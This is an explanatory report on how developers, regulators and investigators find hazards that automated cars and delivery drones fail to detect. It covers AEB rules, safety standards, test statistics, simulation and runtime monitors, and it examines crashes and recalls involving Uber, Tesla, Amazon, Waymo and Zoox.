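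The test conditions exclude many situations in which a machine might miss a hazard. The road must be dry and free of debris, with no rain, fog or smoke, and the sensors must be clean. Nothing may hang over the road, and no other objects may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path unless the test calls for them. Tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight, so they do not cover flashing lights at night. A car could therefore pass without having to detect a chain, a cable, a fallen branch or an animal.

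NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking rule, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers have another year. In November 2024, the agency clarified a few technical points but refused the industry's other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal court in January 2025 to review the rule, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reconsidered the rule.

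On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. The 2029 deadline remained in force because the agency was still asking for public comments, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

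Carmakers argue that the rule is practically impossible to meet with current technology and would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. Both sides have a point, because some cars still miss pedestrians at 40 km/h in the IIHS tests, but the Subaru, which performed much better, was already on sale in 2023.

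### Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP, a European safety organization, rates cars for buyers but cannot ban them from sale. Its 2026 scheme awards up to 100 points for crash avoidance, 60 of them for frontal collisions, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The tests took effect in January 2026, and the current version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* dates from July 2026.

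Euro NCAP now also tests whether performance holds up when conditions change. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes how a laboratory should check a manufacturer's claimed performance under such changes, which include a different speed or starting position, roadside clutter, an obstructed view and glare. In one variation, an adult dummy crosses the road at 8 km/h, faster than an ordinary walk. Such variations make it harder to tune a car to one exact test. None of the document's headings covers the dummy's clothing, which Kidd and Spivey recommend varying.

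Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) still specifies targets that represent road users, namely adult and child pedestrians, bicyclists and motorcyclists. All are built to international standards so that laboratories get comparable results. A standard target also gives developers something specific to optimize for. A good score is strong evidence that a car brakes for people who look like the dummy, but little evidence that it brakes for a sofa or a low cable.

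### Hazards without a malfunction

Since official tests cover so few obstacles, developers have to look for other dangerous situations themselves. The usual safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. But when the Honda drove into the dummy with reflective strips, its camera, computer and brakes may all have worked as designed.

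ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers this gap by addressing hazards that arise because the design cannot handle a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It calls the design weakness a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstances that expose it a "triggering condition". For the Honda, the insufficiency may be that the detector cannot recognize a person whose outline is broken up, and the triggering condition is reflective strips at night. The car then fails to brake.

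A developer who follows the standard first defines what the system should do and its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which it should work. The developer then looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and judges how much harm they could cause. If the risk is too high, the developer changes the system, for example by adding training data or another sensor, or narrows its operational design domain. Next, the developer tests the system under the known triggering conditions, then searches more broadly for unknown ones. This search continues after the system goes on sale.

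The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Known hazards are the easiest to test. Probably no developer had considered a cord tied to a plastic chair and stretched across a street until a car hit one. Finding such cases requires varied driving, incident reports and deliberate searches for odd situations, and no test can prove that the search is complete.

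ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Safety and artificial intelligence*, adds guidance for vehicle systems that use machine learning. Developers who follow it turn safety goals into requirements for the model and its data, and check whether the data represents the conditions the car will meet. If a system has to avoid chains, the developer should be able to show that the training and test sets contain correctly labeled chains in varied light. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish before the field is ready for a full standard.

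UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A developer who claims that the car avoids obstacles at parking-lot entrances would have to define those obstacles, present test results and explain why the tests represent real entrances. An independent assessor examines the argument, and the developer must keep checking its assumptions against data from the road. A collision with a chain would count as evidence against the claim, even if it caused no injury.

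None of the three documents sets a maximum miss rate for a chain or a cable. The developer chooses and justifies a target, so two companies could follow the same standard and accept different risks. This suits systems that work in very different places, but it makes the quality of the statistical evidence important.

### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a system meets n hazards and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it misses each hazard with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

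(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 encounters without a miss, the upper bound is 1%. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters if there are no misses, and more if there are any.

| Misses seen | Upper bound on miss rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
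| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 |

Even the Subaru's single collision in 53 runs is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9% under the test conditions.

A good system can fail the test with 30,000 encounters. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without a miss. A developer who wants a fair chance of passing needs either a much better system or a much longer test that allows some misses.

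If each car in a fleet of 2,500 met a chain across its path once a month on real roads, the fleet would need a year to reach 30,000 encounters. Serious crashes are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths. They calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that their fatality rate was no higher than US drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

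Counting video frames instead of encounters makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. A camera that takes ten images a second records 50 frames during a five-second approach to a chain. Six hundred approaches therefore yield 30,000 frames, but the frames from one approach show the same chain in the same light. A common correction is

effective sample size = frames ÷ [1 + (frames per encounter − 1) × correlation between frames]

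With a correlation of 0.9, the 30,000 frames provide about as much information as 665 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to 0.45%. The same problem arises when a robotaxi passes the same driveway every day.

The test encounters also have to resemble those in actual use. If 1 pedestrian in 200 wore reflective strips at night, a random sample of 100 pedestrians would have a 61% chance of including no one wearing them, so a car that missed everyone wearing strips could still get a perfect result. It is more efficient to test each known triggering condition separately, then weight its miss rate by how often the condition occurs.

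### Misses with a shared cause

A second sensor seems to reduce the testing needed. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of hazards, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of encounters. A developer might then test each sensor on a few hundred hazards and multiply the two miss rates.

The misses are unlikely to be independent. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, and a thin wire is hard for both. Two detectors can also share a cause if they learned from data in which nobody labelled chains. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses, or 0.1% of all encounters, come from a cause that defeats both at once. The remaining 0.9% for each sensor are independent:

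both miss = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

This is about 11 times the figure for independent sensors. In 30,000 encounters, the pair would miss about 32 hazards instead of 3. Nearly all of these misses come from the shared cause, so halving each sensor's separate misses lowers the combined rate only to 0.10%, while halving the shared misses lowers it to about 0.06%. Testing the sensors separately can't reveal the problem, because each would still show a miss rate of 1%.

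The calculation also assumes that the car reacts if either sensor reports a hazard, which means it reacts to the false alarms of both. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false alarms become rarer, but the car misses a hazard whenever either sensor does. If each sensor independently misses the hazard in 1% of encounters, the car misses it in 1.99%, about twice the rate of a single sensor. Under this rule, a camera confused by reflective strips could cancel a correct radar detection.

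### Simulation

Computers can simulate 30,000 encounters quickly. Developers can place the same chain in front of a simulated car and vary the light, the background and the angle of approach, including combinations too dangerous to try with real pedestrians. They can also replay a real near miss in simulation after changing the software.

Many driving simulators can't test for missed hazards because they give the planning software a ready-made list of objects with their positions and speeds. This is a sensible way to test whether a car steers around a chain, but it skips detection. To test detection, a simulator has to generate the camera images and lidar points, and the results depend on how realistic these are.

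Artificial images can make a detector look better than it is, which may partly explain why LARAD did much better on pasted obstacles than on real ones. Thirty thousand simulated encounters without a miss put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate in the simulator. For the bound to apply to real streets, the developer would have to show that the software misses the same things there as in the simulator, for instance by recreating track tests in simulation and comparing the results run by run.

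A simulator also contains only what people put into it or what a program generated from existing data. It can show that reflective strips cause misses if an engineer thinks to put them on a simulated pedestrian.

### Consistency tests

Developers can also use metamorphic testing to look for misses in unlabelled recordings. They change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then compare the outputs. If a detector finds a pedestrian in a street image but misses the same pedestrian after they darken the sky slightly, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Some of the inpainting tests described earlier apply the same idea to inserted objects.

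In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) applied metamorphic testing to the lidar software in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They scattered extra points outside the area where the software looks for obstacles, which shouldn't have changed what it detected inside that area. When they added 1,000 points, the software reported fewer obstacles in about a third of the 1,000 test frames. The software is now old, but the experiment shows that a small change in one part of a lidar scan can make software miss an obstacle in another.

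Feldman and colleagues' recording works much like a consistency test with real light. Only the emergency lights changed, while the car and camera stayed the same, so the researchers didn't need a large labelled dataset to see that something was wrong.

The test measures consistency, not accuracy, so a detector passes if it misses a chain in both the original image and the altered one. The developer also has to decide which changes shouldn't affect the detector's output. A little simulated fog shouldn't hide a pedestrian, but enough fog will, and a detector that still reports one may be relying on the crosswalk as a cue.

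### Monitors for missed objects

A runtime monitor is software that looks for signs of failure while the system is in use. The simplest monitors check the sensors. FMVSS 127 will require cars to detect malfunctions continuously, including poor performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver. NHTSA's November 2026 proposal would add test procedures for this requirement. A monitor that checks only the sensors can detect mud on a camera, but it can't detect the failure when a clean camera records a chain and the detector treats it as background.

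Other monitors check the output for contradictions. If a van disappears from the detections in the middle of an open road, it is probably still there. If lidar points rise from the road where the camera software reports free space, something may be standing there. A car that repeatedly appears and disappears in time with flashing lights would also be suspicious. Checks over time need at least one detection, so they can't catch a chain that the detector never found, but comparing sensors can if one of them recorded it.

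A monitor can also be a neural network. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) trained one to examine the internal features of a traffic-sign detector and flag signs that the detector missed. This can work when the features still contain traces of an object that the final layers failed to detect. It is less likely to work for a wire whose trace disappeared in an early layer, or for an object unlike anything in the monitor's own training data.

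False alerts limit all these monitors because real misses are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misses but raises a false alert on 0.1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that is 36 false alerts an hour. If the detector misses one hazard every 100 hours, there will be about 4,000 false alerts for each genuine one. Requiring alerts to persist over several frames would remove many of them, but the delay would leave less distance for braking. Even slowing a little at each alert is impractical if alerts come every two minutes.

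## Accident investigations

Unlike a track test or a simulation, an accident investigation starts with a hazard that nobody caught in time. It uses the vehicle's logs to find out when each sensor responded, how the software interpreted the data, and why the brakes came on late or not at all. However, a single crash can't establish a failure rate. Uber's test cars had driven the route of the best-documented crash about 50,000 times, but neither that number nor the crash shows how often the software had made the same mistake when nobody was in the way.

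In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, carries out the most detailed of these investigations. It looks for causes and recommends changes but doesn't assign legal blame.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo SUV, hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a street-lit road away from any crosswalk. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, still in development, with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

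The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". For most labels, it predicted a path by combining the object's earlier positions with a typical goal, such as driving along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

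| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
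| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her when she was about 107 m away. The software tracked her from then until the crash, but didn't treat her as a hazard until 1.2 seconds before impact. A benchmark that only checked for a bounding box around her would have scored nearly every frame as a success.

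The software failed partly because it needed at least two positions to detect motion, and each change of label erased the earlier ones. Its assumptions about goals were also at fault. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough to provide a little history, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could use such a person's speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

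Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing in the middle of a block while the cars were driving themselves, so Uber could not have overlooked such crossings as a rare case.

### Braking limits and a one-second delay

A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was then about 50 m from the point of impact and moving at 44.6 mph. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car would have travelled about 26 m in the 1.4 seconds before braking reached its maximum and another 16 m before stopping, a total of 42 m.

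By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained, and no braking within Uber's limits could prevent the collision. The software classed this as an emergency, which triggered what Uber called action suppression. It held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

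Its speed had already dropped slightly before the emergency, from 44.8 to 43.2 mph, but that was for a planned right turn.

Police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². If the brakes worked instantly, it would stop from 43.2 mph in about 21 m, just short of the woman. But brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the SUV would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

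Uber told the board that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. That concern was reasonable, but the delay also applied to real hazards, when the car had no time to spare. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then, however, its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen on the 45 mph roads of Tempe.

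### The operator

Uber relied on the operator to see the hazard and take over in an emergency. She began looking down towards the centre console 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked at the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving.

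The woman would have been visible to someone watching the road. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same SUV in the same lighting spotted a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 m). That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so an ordinary driver would probably have to be closer to see a pedestrian. Even half that distance would have given a driver almost 5 seconds at the speed of the crash.

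In recordings from both the dashboard camera and the driving system's forward camera, however, the woman appears only about 2 seconds before impact, shoes first. Investigators who visited the site at night could see considerably more than the dashboard recording showed. Anyone who saw only the video could easily have concluded that she came out of the dark too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from the software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. This ordering makes sense for a test programme, where the operator is there because everyone expects the software to fail at times, but it would make less sense for a car with nobody in the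 driver's seat.

### Replaying the crash

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it tested the timing of the brakes but not whether the camera would have recognized a person behind a bicycle at night.

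Uber also replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which it had changed to keep an object's history when the label changed and to allow for people crossing mid-block. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The engineers knew about this crash when they made the changes, so the result shows that they fixed these faults, but it's weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

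### Williston and Mountain View

The NTSB found that the collision-avoidance systems in two fatal Tesla crashes did not identify the obstacle. Both drivers were using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck's trailer that was crossing the highway. The board found that the car's systems were not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. They didn't identify this one, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked. Tesla had at first pointed to the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which would make low contrast the problem rather than the design.

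In March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, left its lane and entered the paved wedge between a highway and an exit. The car sped up in the last few seconds because it no longer had a vehicle ahead to follow, and it hit a crash attenuator, a barrier meant to cushion collisions, at about 71 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the steering error to limitations in the software that processed the camera images. The collision-avoidance systems did not detect the barrier and were not designed to.

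These findings don't show whether the raw data contained usable information about the barrier or the trailer. A trailer fills a large part of the image at close range, but a system designed mainly to recognize vehicles from behind can still miss it. The Uber car did have a label, "other", for objects it could not classify, but it treated them as stationary.

### Amazon's drones and the crane

Much less is public about Amazon's delivery drones. The MK30, a six-propeller drone that weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kg), uses lidar among its sensors. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) describes two test crashes in Oregon in December 2024 in which the lidar registered rain as the ground. The drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up and fell. An NTSB investigation found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive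 to rain. The error was a false detection rather than a missed hazard.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the board's records, reproduces the factual narrative for the first collision. The morning was calm and clear, with visibility of 10 miles. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day. They scanned it at about 6:58 that morning and found no obstacles. The crane operator raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, the operator felt something hit the crane, stopped work and was still assessing the damage when the second drone struck.

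The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's top was at about 197 feet. The first drone's data ends at about 200 feet, some 150 feet west of the crane, although the operator estimated that the drones had hit it at 150 to 165 feet. The narrative doesn't resolve this difference, report what the drones' sensors registered, or give a probable cause. The record for the second drone, also on NTSB Reports, is a factual report too.

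Within days, Amazon said it was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The company planned to change its procedures to allow for obstacles that move. Its claim could be true in the narrow sense that nothing malfunctioned, which may also be true of the Honda that hit the dummy in reflective strips. To evaluate the claim, an outsider would need to know whether Amazon had designed the drone to detect a crane in its path or relied on the rooftop scans for that.

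### Two cables, a year apart

On 18 November 2025, 13 days after Amazon started deliveries in Waco, Texas, an Amazon MK30 drone hit an overhead internet cable while climbing after a delivery. DroneXL, citing video that CNBC verified, reports that the cable caught one of the drone's six propellers. The drone then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, an automatic descent for unexpected situations. Nobody was hurt, and Amazon paid for the repair, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*.

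The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened an investigation. Its statement in Reuters' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* (2025) gives the time and place but no cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) declined to investigate, calling the collision a "non-action event", as Daleo reported in *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. That is understandable for an accident without injuries, but the most thorough investigators therefore did not examine a very informative kind of miss. The drone had descended into the yard before it climbed out again, so its logs might show whether the cable appeared in the sensor data on the way down, on the way up or not at all, and whether the software detected it and then lost it. Thin cables are hard for both cameras and lidar to detect, but no investigator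 has said that this was the reason here.

A similar collision followed on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan. An MK30 had dropped off a bottle of shampoo and was taking off when it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The drone came down on a neighbour's garage. The customer said he had realized it was under a wire and was going to come up into it, so at least one person on the ground had noticed the cable.

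Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that the FAA had opened an investigation. When Mint published its report, the NTSB had not decided whether to join, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating.

Michael Healander, who runs the drone traffic coordination company Airspace Link, told Javed that some locations aren't mapped well enough, and suggested more detection on the aircraft itself (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). Healander commented as an outside expert whose company works with Amazon's drone traffic, not as an investigator.

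A useful rate would divide the two cable strikes by the number of times a drone passed close to a cable. Strikes look rare compared with the nearly 6,000 packages a day that Amazon says its drones deliver, but most of those deliveries may be to yards with no cable overhead, which don't test a drone's ability to avoid one. The count of strikes may also be incomplete. The FAA told Javed that operators must report incidents that involve serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, so a drone that touched a cable without breaking it might never be counted.

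### Helicopter pilots and wires

Human pilots have long hit wires while flying helicopters at low altitude, often in daylight and good weather. Some never see the wire. Others know about it, and may even have flown over it earlier on the same job, but lose track of it while spraying a field or watching a different wire. This second kind of accident is more like the tracker's failure than the detector's, because the pilot had the information and stopped using it. Helicopter makers expect both kinds of failure, and many helicopters carry blades above and below the cockpit to cut wires the pilot fails to avoid.

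Having a person on board doesn't guarantee that an aircraft will avoid a cable. But accident records can't show whether drones do better or worse, because they don't include the wires that each aircraft avoided, and the aircraft spend different amounts of time near wires. A crop-spraying helicopter may spend hours near them, while a delivery drone passes through wire height for a few seconds at each house.

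### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California, even though its detection apparently worked. The car was travelling at 17 mph when she ran across the road. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV and braked to under 6 mph before contact. She had minor injuries.

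The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms the Waymo car's initial speed and establishes from video that it braked. It reports that five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, and that the girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation, had described the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't give the moment of detection, so Waymo is still the only source for the claim that its car detected her at once.

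Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison seems to assume that the human would also have started at 17 mph. But a driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car was appropriately cautious in those surroundings.

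A small difference in speed would have mattered. For a given distance and braking force, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount:

initial speed² − speed at contact² = 2 × deceleration × braking distance

According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the pedestrian. Under constant braking, the distance covered is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed, which here is 17² − 6², or 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires a drop of only 225, so a car that began braking at the same place and just as hard from that speed would have stopped before it reached her. The speed limit where she crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

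## Safety recalls and defect investigations of automated vehicles

An accident investigation explains one crash, whereas a safety recall covers every vehicle with the same defect, including those that have never crashed. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a report with NHTSA, called a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it. The report gives the defect, the number of vehicles, the remedy and the events that led to the recall. Waymo and Zoox own their driverless cars, so they can usually apply the remedy themselves by updating the software.

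NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect that the manufacturer hasn't reported. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, the last step of an investigation, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). A recall query checks whether an earlier recall solved the problem.

The table lists six recalls of driverless cars. The last column is an interpretation of each manufacturer's wording, because the reports don't use a common set of stages.

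| Recall | Vehicles | Hazard | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection or response |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | Person lying beside the car | Tracking |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school bus | Response, after a correct stop |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Response |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | Recognition, response or both |
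| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | Heavy smoke | Detection |

### Chains and gates

In May 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo and asked about seven collisions with chains or gates. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. The 16 collisions took place between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody.

Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the car responded. Read literally, this covers only barriers that the software detected in some way, perhaps too late or in the wrong position, though Waymo may not have meant it so strictly. In the report's separate field for the cause of the defect, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported".

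Waymo released improved software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across its fleet by 26 December, more than four months before it filed the recall. It says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figure. A Waymo car touched a chain in Tempe at 2 miles per hour in April 2025, after the update, so the problem had not gone away. One contact at that speed is still compatible with a large improvement.

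### Smoke over a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. No cones marked off the scene. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote Zoox employee. Afterwards, first responders put out cones to block two of the three lanes.

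In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Smoke has no clear edge and varies in thickness, and a car doesn't need to stop for a thin haze. Smoke also hides other hazards, such as firefighters and hoses, so a car that treats it as empty space may be driving towards objects it cannot detect.

Zoox describes its update, released on 15 July, as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect smoke. The earlier software could therefore recognize some smoke, but the company doesn't explain why it failed this time or what finally made the car brake. The car may have detected the smoke late, or detected a fire engine or a person once it was close enough.

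Zoox found no similar event in its records, and this one injured nobody. The company may have filed the recall partly under regulatory pressure. A week earlier, the top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### A fallen scooter rider

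An earlier Zoox recall addressed software that could lose track of a person after detecting them. In San Francisco on 8 May 2025, someone on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that a car stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could set off "without continuing to detect" a person lying in certain places beside it. Zoox describes this as a loss of tracking in one part of the report and a failure to detect the person in another. These descriptions could both be right if the sensors cover the ground close to the car poorly, so that a person who falls there drops out of the detections and the tracker then deletes their track.

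Deleting a person from the tracker's record is dangerous when the software last detected them within a metre of the wheels, because someone lying there can hardly have left unnoticed. The tracker could keep the person on record until a sensor confirms that the space is empty. Zoox installed an update within two weeks but doesn't say what it changed.

### Flooded roads

Waymo's flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo reports that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

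Because depth is hard to judge from an image, the software has to act on a probability, as the word "potentially" suggests. If it weighs the cost of each mistake, it should stop when

probability that the water is too deep > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of driving in)

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a puddle, the car should stop when the probability that the water is deep is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A needless stop is worse on a fast road, because another car may hit the stationary one from behind. If driving into deep water is only five times as bad as stopping there, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. Slowing down is a sensible compromise if it gives the car time to judge the depth, but not if the car then enters the water anyway.

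As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop sending cars where and when faster roads had an elevated risk of flooding. This narrows the operational design domain without improving the car's response to water. It works only as well as Waymo can predict where roads will flood. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that the company had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

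### Construction zones on freeways

In spring 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of freeways. The company describes two groups of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo says the cars "did not recognize" the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

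Waymo says the Bay Area events happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. People treat a row of cones as a boundary. Software that treats each cone as a separate small obstacle counts the gaps between them as free space, so a car can enter a coned-off lane even if it detects every cone.

The second reason would be a planning failure. If a slow vehicle blocks the car's lane and the software rates hitting it as far worse than crossing a row of cones, the software would treat the closed lane as the safer path. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

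The 13 events were probably not independent. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. Cars that run the same software may each make the same mistake when they reach a closure. The events may therefore come from only a few separate failures, but they also show that one failure can repeat several times in a day.

Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated the software between 16 and 29 June. Waymo said the new version recognized construction zones better and gave them more priority. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car "may be in a construction zone", whereas the old version had required certainty. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed remote staff to help more often.

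Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of the Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delays in communicating with remote helpers matter much more at freeway speeds. At 70 mph, a car travels 94 m in the three seconds that a short exchange might take.

### California's freeway ban

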